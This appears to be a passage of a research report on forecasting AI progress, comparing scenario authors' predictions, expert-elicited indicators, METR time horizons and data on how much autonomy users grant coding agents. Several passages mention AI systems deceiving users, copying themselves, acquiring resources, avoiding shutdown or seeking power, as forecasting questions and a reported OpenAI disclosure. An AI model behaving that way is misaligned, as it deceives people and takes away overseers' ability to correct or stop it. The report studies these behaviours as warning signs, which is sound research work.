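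These thresholds are more exact than most scenario writers attempt, though the definitions include no dates. They are less useful as indicators, because people outside AI companies mostly see effects, and CFG left two of those, AI uptake (over a billion weekly users) and job losses, out of its nine variables. It did so because both depend largely on other variables, which is sensible for building scenarios with different causes. But outsiders can count users, and they may not know if a company has agents that could triple the pace of its research.

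### What the rival authors agree on

At a two-day workshop in July 2025, people from the *AI 2027* and *Normal Technology* camps looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) explains what both camps expect. The camps' remaining disagreements are about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything at least as well as the best people, but faster and cheaper.

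| Possible observation | *AI 2027* authors | *Normal Technology* authors |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches experts on most current benchmarks within a few years | Expected | Expected |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | No great surprise | No great surprise |
| AI handles everyday tasks reliably within ten years | Probable | Improbable |
| AI automates AI research and improves itself | Probable within a decade | Would make their thesis more likely to be wrong |
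| Strong AGI arrives within a decade | Probable | Would mean their view had failed |

The first two rows have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The other three would separate the views, but two of them may take a decade to settle. Narayanan seems to have offered an earlier test. According to a comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025–26. The test has a date, but someone would still have to define "fairly general" and "worked".

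Some of the shared forecasts already look too cautious. Kapoor and colleagues expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach, so the discovery wasn't fully independent, but it came more than two years before the forecast date.

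Kapoor and colleagues called for metrics that would tell the two futures apart early, and were working on some together.

### Newman's list, nearly two years on

In January 2025, the software engineer Steve Newman tried to draw up a list of leading indicators in *Are we on the brink of AGI?* (Newman, 2025). He wrote out a slow and a fast scenario, then looked for differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity. In the slow scenario, AI has had no earth-shaking effect by 2035. Even in the fast one, he had trouble imagining AGI before the end of 2028. If AI was advancing quickly, he expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on more or less all of them in 2026.

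The first two rows below were a single item on his list.

| Item | Number or date given | End of 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better reasoning, up to superhuman benchmark scores | Another major step in 2025; beating specialists on average | Partly | Largely |
| Reasoning about questions with no clear right answer | None | Unclear | Partly |
| Work that draws on a company's own files and history | None | Mostly in coding | Partly |
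| Fewer silly mistakes, more resistance to trickery | None | Unclear | Unclear |
| Widespread use of agents | Coherent plans over several hours | Mostly in coding | Yes in coding, unclear elsewhere |
| Use for longer and longer tasks | None | Partly | Yes in software |
| Adoption beyond enthusiasts | None | Unclear | Partly |
| A larger and broadly better model | Preferably by the end of 2025 | Larger, but no leap | Probably |
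| Geometric growth in data-centre spending | None | Yes | Probably |
| Breakthroughs as big as reasoning models | At least one a year | No clear case | Unclear |

The clearest gain is on a test Newman named, Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many disciplines. Phan and colleagues introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) and reported a best score of 8% on the full set. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools. Newman would call a score superhuman if it beat the combined score of elite specialists, each answering the questions in their exact field. We can't tell whether 74.2% meets that standard without a score for those specialists.

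This leap is weaker evidence for separating the trajectories than it looks. In Newman's slow scenario, reasoning models also post ever more impressive benchmark results, but with less effect on real work. The sceptics also signed the piece by Kapoor and colleagues, which lists the same exam among the benchmarks that AI might master by 2027 or 2028.

Progress on messier questions would separate Newman's scenarios better, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising ideas, on tasks with checkable answers. Models did worse when answers were harder to check. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals, and the best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared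 with an estimated 77% for people.

Predictions about long tasks also vary with the reliability required. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed half the time at some easy-to-check software tasks that take a person years. At 90% reliability, it predicted success only on tasks that take hours or days. Newman's item doesn't specify a reliability, so it could be graded at either level. AI has also improved at work outside software. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

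Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that general personal assistants struggled to win users in 2025 while coding agents took off. The wider economic effects were still modest in November 2026, when the economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Newman had already allowed that regulation or entrenched interests might hold agents back even if AGI was close. But if slow adoption is equally likely in both scenarios, then so is rapid adoption, and observing either one would not help tell the scenarios apart.

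Resistance to trickery is the hardest item to grade. Many more agent incidents are public now than in 2025, but nobody can tell whether agents became easier or harder to fool without knowing how much they were used.

Companies trained models much larger than GPT-4 in 2025, yet Redwood Research judged that year's progress only somewhat faster than the historical rate. In 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored above the company's long-term trend, according to Lifland and colleagues, but that doesn't prove it was larger. Larger models are also a weak indicator because Newman expected them in the slow scenario too. For spending on data centres, Newman's list sets no useful threshold, since any steady percentage growth is geometric, even 3% a year. Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew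 about 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Without a threshold, we can't use Newman's list to judge whether that is fast enough.

On balance, 2025 looked more like the slow scenario and 2026 looks more like the fast one. But six of the ten rows have no number or date, so someone could still defend the opposite verdict. A better version of the agent item might read: "By 31 December 2026, a quarter of firms with over 250 staff report in a national survey that they let agents work unattended for at least two hours a week." Newman would then have given the item's probability under each scenario.

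He thought the most important question was probably how much AI was speeding up AI research, but doubted that outsiders would be able to tell. Outsiders now have an estimate from METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

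Newman's slow scenario contains a similar number, but it measures something different. In that scenario, AI speeds up the people looking for breakthroughs "by only a factor of two". Researchers who work twice as fast still have to wait for computing power, so overall progress speeds up by less than a factor of two. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold gain in overall progress therefore matters much more than the same gain in employees' productivity. A forecast of "twofold acceleration" that didn't specify which kind of gain it meant would fit both of Newman's scenarios.

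### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* contains dates and numbers, so its predictions can be checked against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, compared actual progress with each quantitative prediction and estimated that progress overall was at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

Some measures kept much closer to the scenario's predictions than others. The scenario predicted that the share of problems AI could solve in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best score by then was 74.5%, so the actual gain was less than a fifth of the predicted one. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than the scenario predicted for its leading company.

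The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories and got 58% to 66%. A simple average over the individual predictions gave 75%, and the median of those predictions was 84%, but 7 of the 15 concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. They had good reason to prefer categories, since they were more uncertain about what computing power would achieve than about how much companies would buy.

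In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. Since the previous grading, they had dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included the slow SWE-bench result, and the computing predictions for late 2025, so the higher figure reflects both newer data and a different set of predictions. They also counted misses: a survey didn't show the predicted rise in public concern about AI, and China hadn't merged its AI companies' projects. By November, AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario, by METR's estimate.

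Some outside graders initially judged the forecast more favorably. *Checking in on AI-2027* found in autumn 2025 that progress was only about a month behind, with every prediction for August essentially met by the end of September. A reader replied that August was only about four months after publication, so a month's delay meant progress was running 20% to 25% slow, and that forecasting a few months ahead was not much of an achievement. The SWE-bench score was still only 81% at the end of the year, which also contradicts the favorable assessment.

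Other critics, readers of the AI Futures Project's blog, objected that estimates of how much AI speeds up research rest mostly on developers' self-reports. A METR experiment with early-2025 tools supported their objection, finding that experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. The project answered that it wished it had better estimates and had set its starting figure too high because METR hadn't yet published the experiment. Another reader distrusted revenue as an indicator, because much of it in 2026 came from pilot projects and deals in which suppliers financed their own customers.

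The rescaled forecast is more doubtful than the grades. Lifland and Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress continued at 65% of the predicted pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This assumes the leap will happen, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute. The forecasters' correct predictions about revenue and benchmarks in 2025 show that they understood the industry, but hardly favour one view over the other.

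### When no indicator can help yet

If everything that could happen before some date is equally probable under two trajectories, no indicator can separate them before then. The two endings of CFG's Plateau scenario share one story until mid-2027, when the leading company finishes an enormous training run. In one ending, the new model disappoints and AI stocks crash. In the other, it works well, competitors copy it, and criminals turn a freely available version into a hacking tool. Someone watching agent adoption in 2026 could learn whether the world looked like Plateau, but not which ending was coming.

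Unlike the two consultants' vagueness, this kind of overlap can't be fixed by adding numbers. A planner should write down the date when the ranges are expected to separate and treat evidence from before then as neutral. Otherwise each year of unremarkable news will seem to support whichever future the planner already expected.

An outcome that is very unlikely under two views can still separate them, even if their main predictions overlap. Before METR's estimate, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. If a model based on the *Normal Technology* view had given 0.5%, observing that speed-up would have favoured the faster view by up to 8 to 1. But METR's estimate is too rough to justify so large an update. If the pace were 1.3 instead of 2, AI's share of the speed-up would be only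 about 1.2-fold, which fits the joint statement's expectation that research would accelerate, "but not dramatically so".

Still, the estimate changed forecasts substantially. Lifland and colleagues now expect that AI able to replace a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar shifts by others, along with the views of many sceptics.

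A decision that must be made before the trajectories separate has to rely on measures worth taking in all of them. Kapoor and colleagues agreed on several such measures: independent audits of AI systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and not giving AI autonomous control of critical systems.

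## Asking experts and forecasters for informative indicators

Newman drew his indicators from two scenarios he had written himself. Another approach is to ask many people what would change their minds. Forecasting tournaments mostly reward accurate answers to questions that someone else has chosen, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* argued that they should also reward people for finding early-warning indicators. Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for signs of danger from AI, then had skilled forecasters estimate how much they would learn from each one.

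### Conditional trees

A conditional tree links nearer events to a distant outcome. In this study, the outcome was AI causing the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of them worried about AI, and three "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments. Each interview took about an hour:

1. The interviewee estimated the probability of the outcome.
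2. The interviewee brainstormed events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, and would raise that estimate a lot. Each event had to be at least 10% likely.
3. The interviewee picked the best event, or combined several, and gave a new estimate of the outcome on the assumption that it had happened.
4. The interviewer repeated the exercise for two later dates.

A separate team turned these events into questions that could be settled by checking facts. For example, one expert suggested that AI might buy over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own. The finished question is whether at least one of three things will happen by 2030. The first is that a senior executive of a large goods-producing, retail or wholesale company states that AI does at least 40% of the company's purchasing autonomously. The second is that a survey of chief executives finds that AI autonomously does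 10% of S&P 500 companies' purchasing. The third is that AI products that make complex, novel purchases reach $10 billion in sales or a million users.

The interviews produced 75 questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, estimating how likely the event it described was and how likely extinction would be if it happened. Most of the questions kept for the main survey had scored well with these forecasters or with colleagues standing in for the experts. The same eight forecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. They also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Eleven experts each rated a few questions.

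These are some of the superforecasters' ratings, with the value of information as a share of its maximum:

| Event | Origin | Average probability | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people unintentionally and the response barely reduces the risk of a repeat | Interview | 6% | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI shuts many people out of bank accounts, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | Interview | 16% | 3.55% |
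| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | Interview | 33% | 1.68% |
| AI passes a well-known Turing test bet by 2030 | Platform | 43% | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence before 2040 | Platform | 53% | 0.14% |
| AI does substantial purchasing on its own by 2030 | Interview | 35% | 0.02% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025). Among later questions, they were eleven times as informative, but this difference could more easily have been due to chance (p = .10).

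The comparison somewhat favors the interviews, because most of their questions had already passed a round of rating, while the platform questions were chosen for popularity. McCaslin and colleagues also included two interview questions picked at random from the lower half of the first round. These scored 0.26% and 0.02%, no better than the best platform questions. Two questions are weak evidence, but they suggest that discarding weak questions matters at least as much as interviewing experts.

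One superforecaster also had a large effect on the results. On the question about AI shutting people out, this person's answers were worth 25% of the maximum, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This person gave the event a 0.5% probability but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Without that rating, the average for the 2030 interview questions would fall by about a third, and their advantage would shrink from nine times to about six.

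### What a ceiling of 6% means

On average, the best of the 23 questions would leave the superforecasters with about 94% of their uncertainty about extinction.

Even so, a score of about 5% can reflect a large change of mind. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25% and the probability of some other event at 20%. If the event happens, their estimate of the catastrophe's probability falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%.

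Even the highest scores are low, partly because 2100 is so far away. The experts' ratings averaged 0.63% for questions resolving by 2030 and 5.9% for those resolving between 2040 and 2070, with a high of 14.7%. Indicators for the state of agent deployment in 2029 should score higher, since much less can happen between the indicator and the outcome. But these scores are a reason to doubt the invented probabilities that gave a change in a coding agent's default settings 22% of the maximum. A planner whose real panel gives a figure like that should check whether it comes from one person's answers.

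### Popular questions and dramatic ones

People usually answer questions on forecasting platforms because the subject interests them, but an interesting event may not be evidence about anything else. The superforecasters thought machines were slightly more likely than not to match human intelligence before 2040, but learning that this had happened would barely have changed their estimates of extinction risk. Popular questions about AI making films and playing chess scored 0.00%.

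A question's value also depends on who answers it. The question about autonomous purchasing ranked last among the superforecasters' 2030 questions but second among the experts'. The four experts who rated it, a very small sample, gave the event a 54% chance on average and would have raised their estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 1.6 if it happened. The colleagues standing in for the experts had ranked the question in the bottom half, so guessing what a group would find informative is a poor substitute for asking its members.

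McCaslin and colleagues noticed a different weakness in the experts, who tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but less dramatic ones. The researchers suspected that the interviews had encouraged this. The scripted question was which event would *most* change the estimate, which favours big shocks over moderate signs that will probably appear. The 10% minimum may also have acted as an anchor. The interviewers often didn't ask how likely the chosen event was, which they later regretted.

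Experts may also think such events are more likely than other people do. They gave a 37% chance that AI would shut many people out of services by 2030, while superforecasters gave 16%. An event that barely meets the 10% minimum by an expert's estimate could be much too unlikely, by everyone else's, to be worth watching. The question writers sometimes dropped conditions to make events more likely.

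### Joining conditions with AND and OR

An interviewee who can't choose between two signs may want to combine them. Suppose each sign has a 70% chance of appearing if agents' autonomy is rising fast and a 30% chance if it isn't, and the signs are independent in each case.

| Question | Yes if autonomy is rising fast | Yes if it isn't | Missed cases | False ones | Likelihood ratio of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
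| Has the first sign appeared? | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 2.3 |
| Have both appeared (AND)? | 49% | 9% | 51% | 9% | 5.4 |
| Has at least one appeared (OR)? | 91% | 51% | 9% | 51% | 1.8 |

Requiring both signs makes a yes more convincing but misses half of the cases where autonomy is rising fast. Accepting either sign misses few of those cases but gives a yes half of the time when autonomy isn't rising fast. At even odds, each rule provides 0.15 bits of information, compared with 0.12 for one sign alone and 0.22 for recording the two answers separately. Anyone who combines signs should therefore keep the separate answers too.

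The experts seem to have preferred joining conditions with AND. Of the 25 interview questions about alignment (whether AI pursues the goals its developers intend), ten combined different themes, eight of them with AND. The question about a million deaths also joins three conditions with AND, which helps explain why the superforecasters gave it only a 6% chance. OR carries the opposite risk, because meeting the easiest condition is enough for a yes. An AI shopping assistant with a million users might resolve the purchasing question as yes even if no large company trusted AI with its procurement.

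Wording can change whether an indicator raises or lowers a forecast. The experts would nearly have doubled their estimates of extinction risk if AI shut many people out of services. When a reader asked why, since a scare could reduce the risk by pushing governments to act, the Forecasting Research Institute replied that experts might not expect that kind of harm to provoke much of a response. In another of its studies, worried participants said they would lower their estimates after a series of escalating AI disasters, mostly for the reason the reader gave. A question about agent failures should therefore state what kind of harm counts, since one failure might point to unsafe delegation and another to retreat.

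### When the raters disagree

That other study was an adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views work together to find out why they disagree. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. They asked both groups how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover) by 2100.

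Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates credited a development outside the project, the attention that AI risk received after the release of GPT-4.

The participants looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer by 2030. The best one asked whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who found demonstrations more convincing than theory, while its absence would reassure the worried group because AI would have advanced for years without showing those abilities. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow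 the expected gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%.

Questions about AI's near-term economic effects and many of its capabilities did little to narrow the gap between the worried group and the sceptics. The worried group learned most from questions about alignment. The sceptics learned most from questions about lethal technologies and AI harmfully seeking power, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

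They could do no better than 5% because most of their dispute was about what would happen after 2030, and no earlier event could settle much of it. If two people would agree once they knew the answer to a question, whatever it was, any disagreement they have now must come from expecting different answers. But in an earlier tournament, the institute had found that experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI's near future and still disagreed about extinction.

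Adversarial collaborations often produce limited agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Do people update as they expect to?

The main objection to all these scores is that they record how people *expect* to change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether anyone forecasts accurately over decades, or makes accurate conditional forecasts at all. Many of their forecasters initially contradicted themselves. For example, someone who puts the probability of extinction at 0.1% can't consistently think that an event with a 20% chance would raise it to 1%, because 20% of 1% is already 0.2%.

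The starting estimates were also unstable. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters raised their probability of extinction about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. Events may have persuaded them, or they may have thought harder about the scenarios. All but one of the 2030 questions would have raised the group's estimates by less than that on average.

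At least one of those questions, whether AI will be found to have behaved deceptively, has arguably resolved already. The easiest of its three conditions to meet is that a leading company publicly reports deceptive behavior by one of its most advanced systems. In 2024, OpenAI reported that a small share of its o1-preview model's answers were deceptive. The superforecasters had given the question a 32% chance of resolving yes and expected a yes to roughly triple their estimates of extinction risk. Such a minor disclosure seems unlikely to have had that effect, but only a follow-up survey could show whether it did. McCaslin and colleagues suggested surveying participants again as questions resolve from 2030.

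Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) covers 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025. It finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, which gives planners no reason to trust only one group's ratings of indicators. The finding doesn't show whether either group changed its long-run views as it should have.

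The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could eventually provide a better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the public, which the institute plans to continue through 2028. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the first update to a question from the panel's first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Repeated answers show whether people have changed their forecasts. To test an indicator, researchers also need a record, made before the event, of how much each person expected it to change their forecast. No published study of AI indicators seems to have compared expected and actual changes yet.

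### A procedure for agent deployment

Someone who wants indicators of agent deployment could adapt the method as follows:

1. Define the outcome. Here it is which of the four trajectories fits best at the end of 2029, judged by the dated ranges for autonomy and incidents.
2. Interview people who use, sell, insure and regulate agents. Ask each for several events that could happen by the end of 2027, including dull ones such as changes in staffing or default settings, and how likely each event is under every trajectory.
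3. Write one or two questions per interview. Set thresholds that make neither answer nearly certain, and note how each question could produce a wrong yes or a wrong no.
4. Have people with different views rate the questions, and send back any ratings that contradict each other. Keep a few low-scoring questions at random to check the filter.
5. When a question resolves, ask the same people for new estimates and compare these with what they had predicted.

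AI could make the rating cheaper. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports no significant difference between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasters. But *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasts, which this method needs, among the remaining challenges for AI. For now, AI ratings are probably best used to sort a long list of drafts, with people checking a sample of the rejects.

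A finished question might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will a survey find that, between July and December 2027, at least 20% of US firms with 250 or more employees let an AI agent pay an outside supplier $1,000 or more without a person approving that payment? |
| AI agent | Software that uses a language model to choose its own next steps and can carry them out. Scheduled payments and fixed rules don't count. |
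| Approval | Before the money left the account, a person saw the payee and the amount and could have refused. Setting a budget in advance doesn't count. |
| Source | A US government survey that asks about this. If there is none, the largest survey of at least 1,000 randomly chosen firms of this size. Results must be out by 30 June 2028. |
| Answer | Yes if the survey's main estimate is 20% or more, no if it is lower. If no survey qualifies, the question is void. |

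The answer could wrongly be yes if firms count automatic subscription renewals. It could also wrongly be no if a clerk approves 400 payments with one click, because the payees and amounts were on the screen even though nobody read them.

Suppose a rater thinks the four trajectories are equally likely and puts the chance of a yes at 10% under supervised growth, 60% under either kind of delegation, and 15% under retreat. The overall chance of a yes is then about 36%, so a rater who says 50% has to revise at least one of these estimates. With these invented numbers, the question provides 0.19 bits, or 9% of the 2 bits needed to identify the trajectory. Like the change in default settings, it can't distinguish safe from unsafe delegation, so the panel would also need a question about harm.

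## Indicators of agent autonomy

An agent's permission, capability and practice can change separately. For an agent that handles invoices, permission is whether the company lets it pay a $1,000 invoice without asking anyone, capability is whether it can pick out the right invoice, and practice is how often it pays one without asking.

The gap between capability and permission affects where the next rise in autonomy could come from. If agents can already do much more than users allow, autonomy could jump without a new model, perhaps because a developer changed a default setting. Test scores would not predict that jump. If users already allow everything agents can do, autonomy will mostly rise as agents improve, so capability becomes a leading indicator.

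The gap between capability and permission also changes differently in each of the four working trajectories. Under supervised growth, the gap widens because capability rises while permission hardly changes. Under safe delegation, the gap narrows, but permission stays within what agents can do reliably. Under unsafe delegation, permission exceeds what agents can do reliably. In a retreat, the gap widens because users take permission back.

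Users may hold back because they don't know what an agent will do. Lassiter and Bent describe a 2026 study in which people hesitated to prompt an agent at all because they were unsure how far it would go, and some misunderstood when they had to take over. Checking an agent's output also takes more work in some jobs than in others. A programmer can run the agent's code to see if it works, while a lawyer may have to redo the research behind a brief.

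### Task time horizons

The task time horizon is the best-known measure of what agents can do unaided. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it by how long tasks take skilled people. METR predicts that an agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours will succeed half the time at tasks that take a human expert two hours. The figure measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

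METR pays professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks as fast as they can, then runs each agent six times on the same tasks. It fits a curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human in minutes, and α and β are the values that best fit that agent's record. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. With invented values of α = 6 and β = 0.75, log₂(t) is 8 and the 50% horizon is 256 minutes, a little over four hours. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of 71 minutes and a 99% horizon of under four minutes. Someone deciding whether an agent may send payments unchecked needs something like the 99% figure. METR doesn't publish one, because measuring it accurately would take many more tasks.

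*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives GPT-4's time horizon as 4 minutes. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's was nearly 5 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by early March that already looked much too low.

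The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks hard enough for it. METR (2026) had expanded its collection to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added much longer and more open-ended tasks and warned that measurement was becoming more difficult. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, for example, its staff considered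 none of the results useful. METR (2026) had already judged Claude Mythos 5.2, one of the newest models, to be a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Some critics dispute METR's numbers. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, reanalysed the data without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. A jump in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Above 30 minutes, each doubling does add nearly the same difficulty, so the finding mostly affects how to interpret the older part of the trend. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that 29% of the tasks have no valid measured human time, so METR uses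 an expert's estimate instead. According to Cotra, this is more common for the long tasks, on which the latest horizon values depend.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. Errors as large as the differences between one person and another could make any model's horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The growth rate of time horizons is therefore a much more reliable indicator than whether a particular model scored 12 hours or 20.

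Even an exact time horizon would describe performance on unusually tidy tasks. METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it times know no more about the project than a new hire would. METR found that agents did much worse when people judged their work as a whole than when it was scored automatically.

### The Remote Labor Index and tests on real work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on paid freelance projects, which are closer to ordinary jobs. It measures how often judges rate the agent's result at least as good as the professional's. The best score rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026. Anthropic reported the later score for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

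A rise of this size could greatly increase the use of agents without increasing their autonomy. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project, an agent's attempt costs $10, and checking the attempt costs $40. A client who tries the agent first, and hires the professional whenever it fails, pays $50 plus $500 times the failure rate. At a success rate of 2.5%, that averages about $538, more than hiring the professional directly. At 41.3%, it averages about $344, nearly a third less. The client still checks every result, as under supervised growth. A client who stopped checking would accept work below the professional standard in 59% of projects.

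Other tests suggest that agents' success varies too much between kinds of work for one number to summarise it. OpenAI reported in November that agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

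Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. At 80% reliability, Naam's extrapolated horizons for recent models are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference probably comes from the extrapolation, which estimates METR horizons from a separate index of test scores. But METR's own warnings about tidy tasks also suggest that its horizons overstate what agents can do at work. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so a planner who took the extrapolated horizon as the limit of safe delegation could delegate tasks years too early.

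### Anthropic's study of permission and practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed public evidence on what users permit agents to do. It draws on sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and on a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code but can't reliably link the calls from customers' agents into sessions, so it had Claude classify each of those calls separately.

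The researchers measured how long each Claude Code turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026.

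Anthropic treats the longest turns as the best sign of where autonomy is heading, since they reflect the most ambitious uses. Their length rose smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. The company concludes from this that existing models could handle more autonomy than they exercised, which it calls a "deployment overhang". The conclusion is plausible, but steady improvements to the Claude Code product would also produce a smooth rise.

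The paper's second piece of evidence for an overhang, or capability that goes unused, is weaker. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better agents would produce the same pattern even if no capability went unused, and Anthropic released stronger models during those months.

Comparing turn length with METR's horizon may exaggerate the overhang. Anthropic compares Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours with a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes, but warns that the two measures aren't directly comparable. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a task that takes a person five hours in one hour, and most of the apparent sevenfold gap disappears. The median turn of 45 seconds is also weak evidence of distrust, because many requests are small.

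Approval settings are a fairly direct indicator of how much autonomy users permit. By default, Claude Code asks before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

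| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

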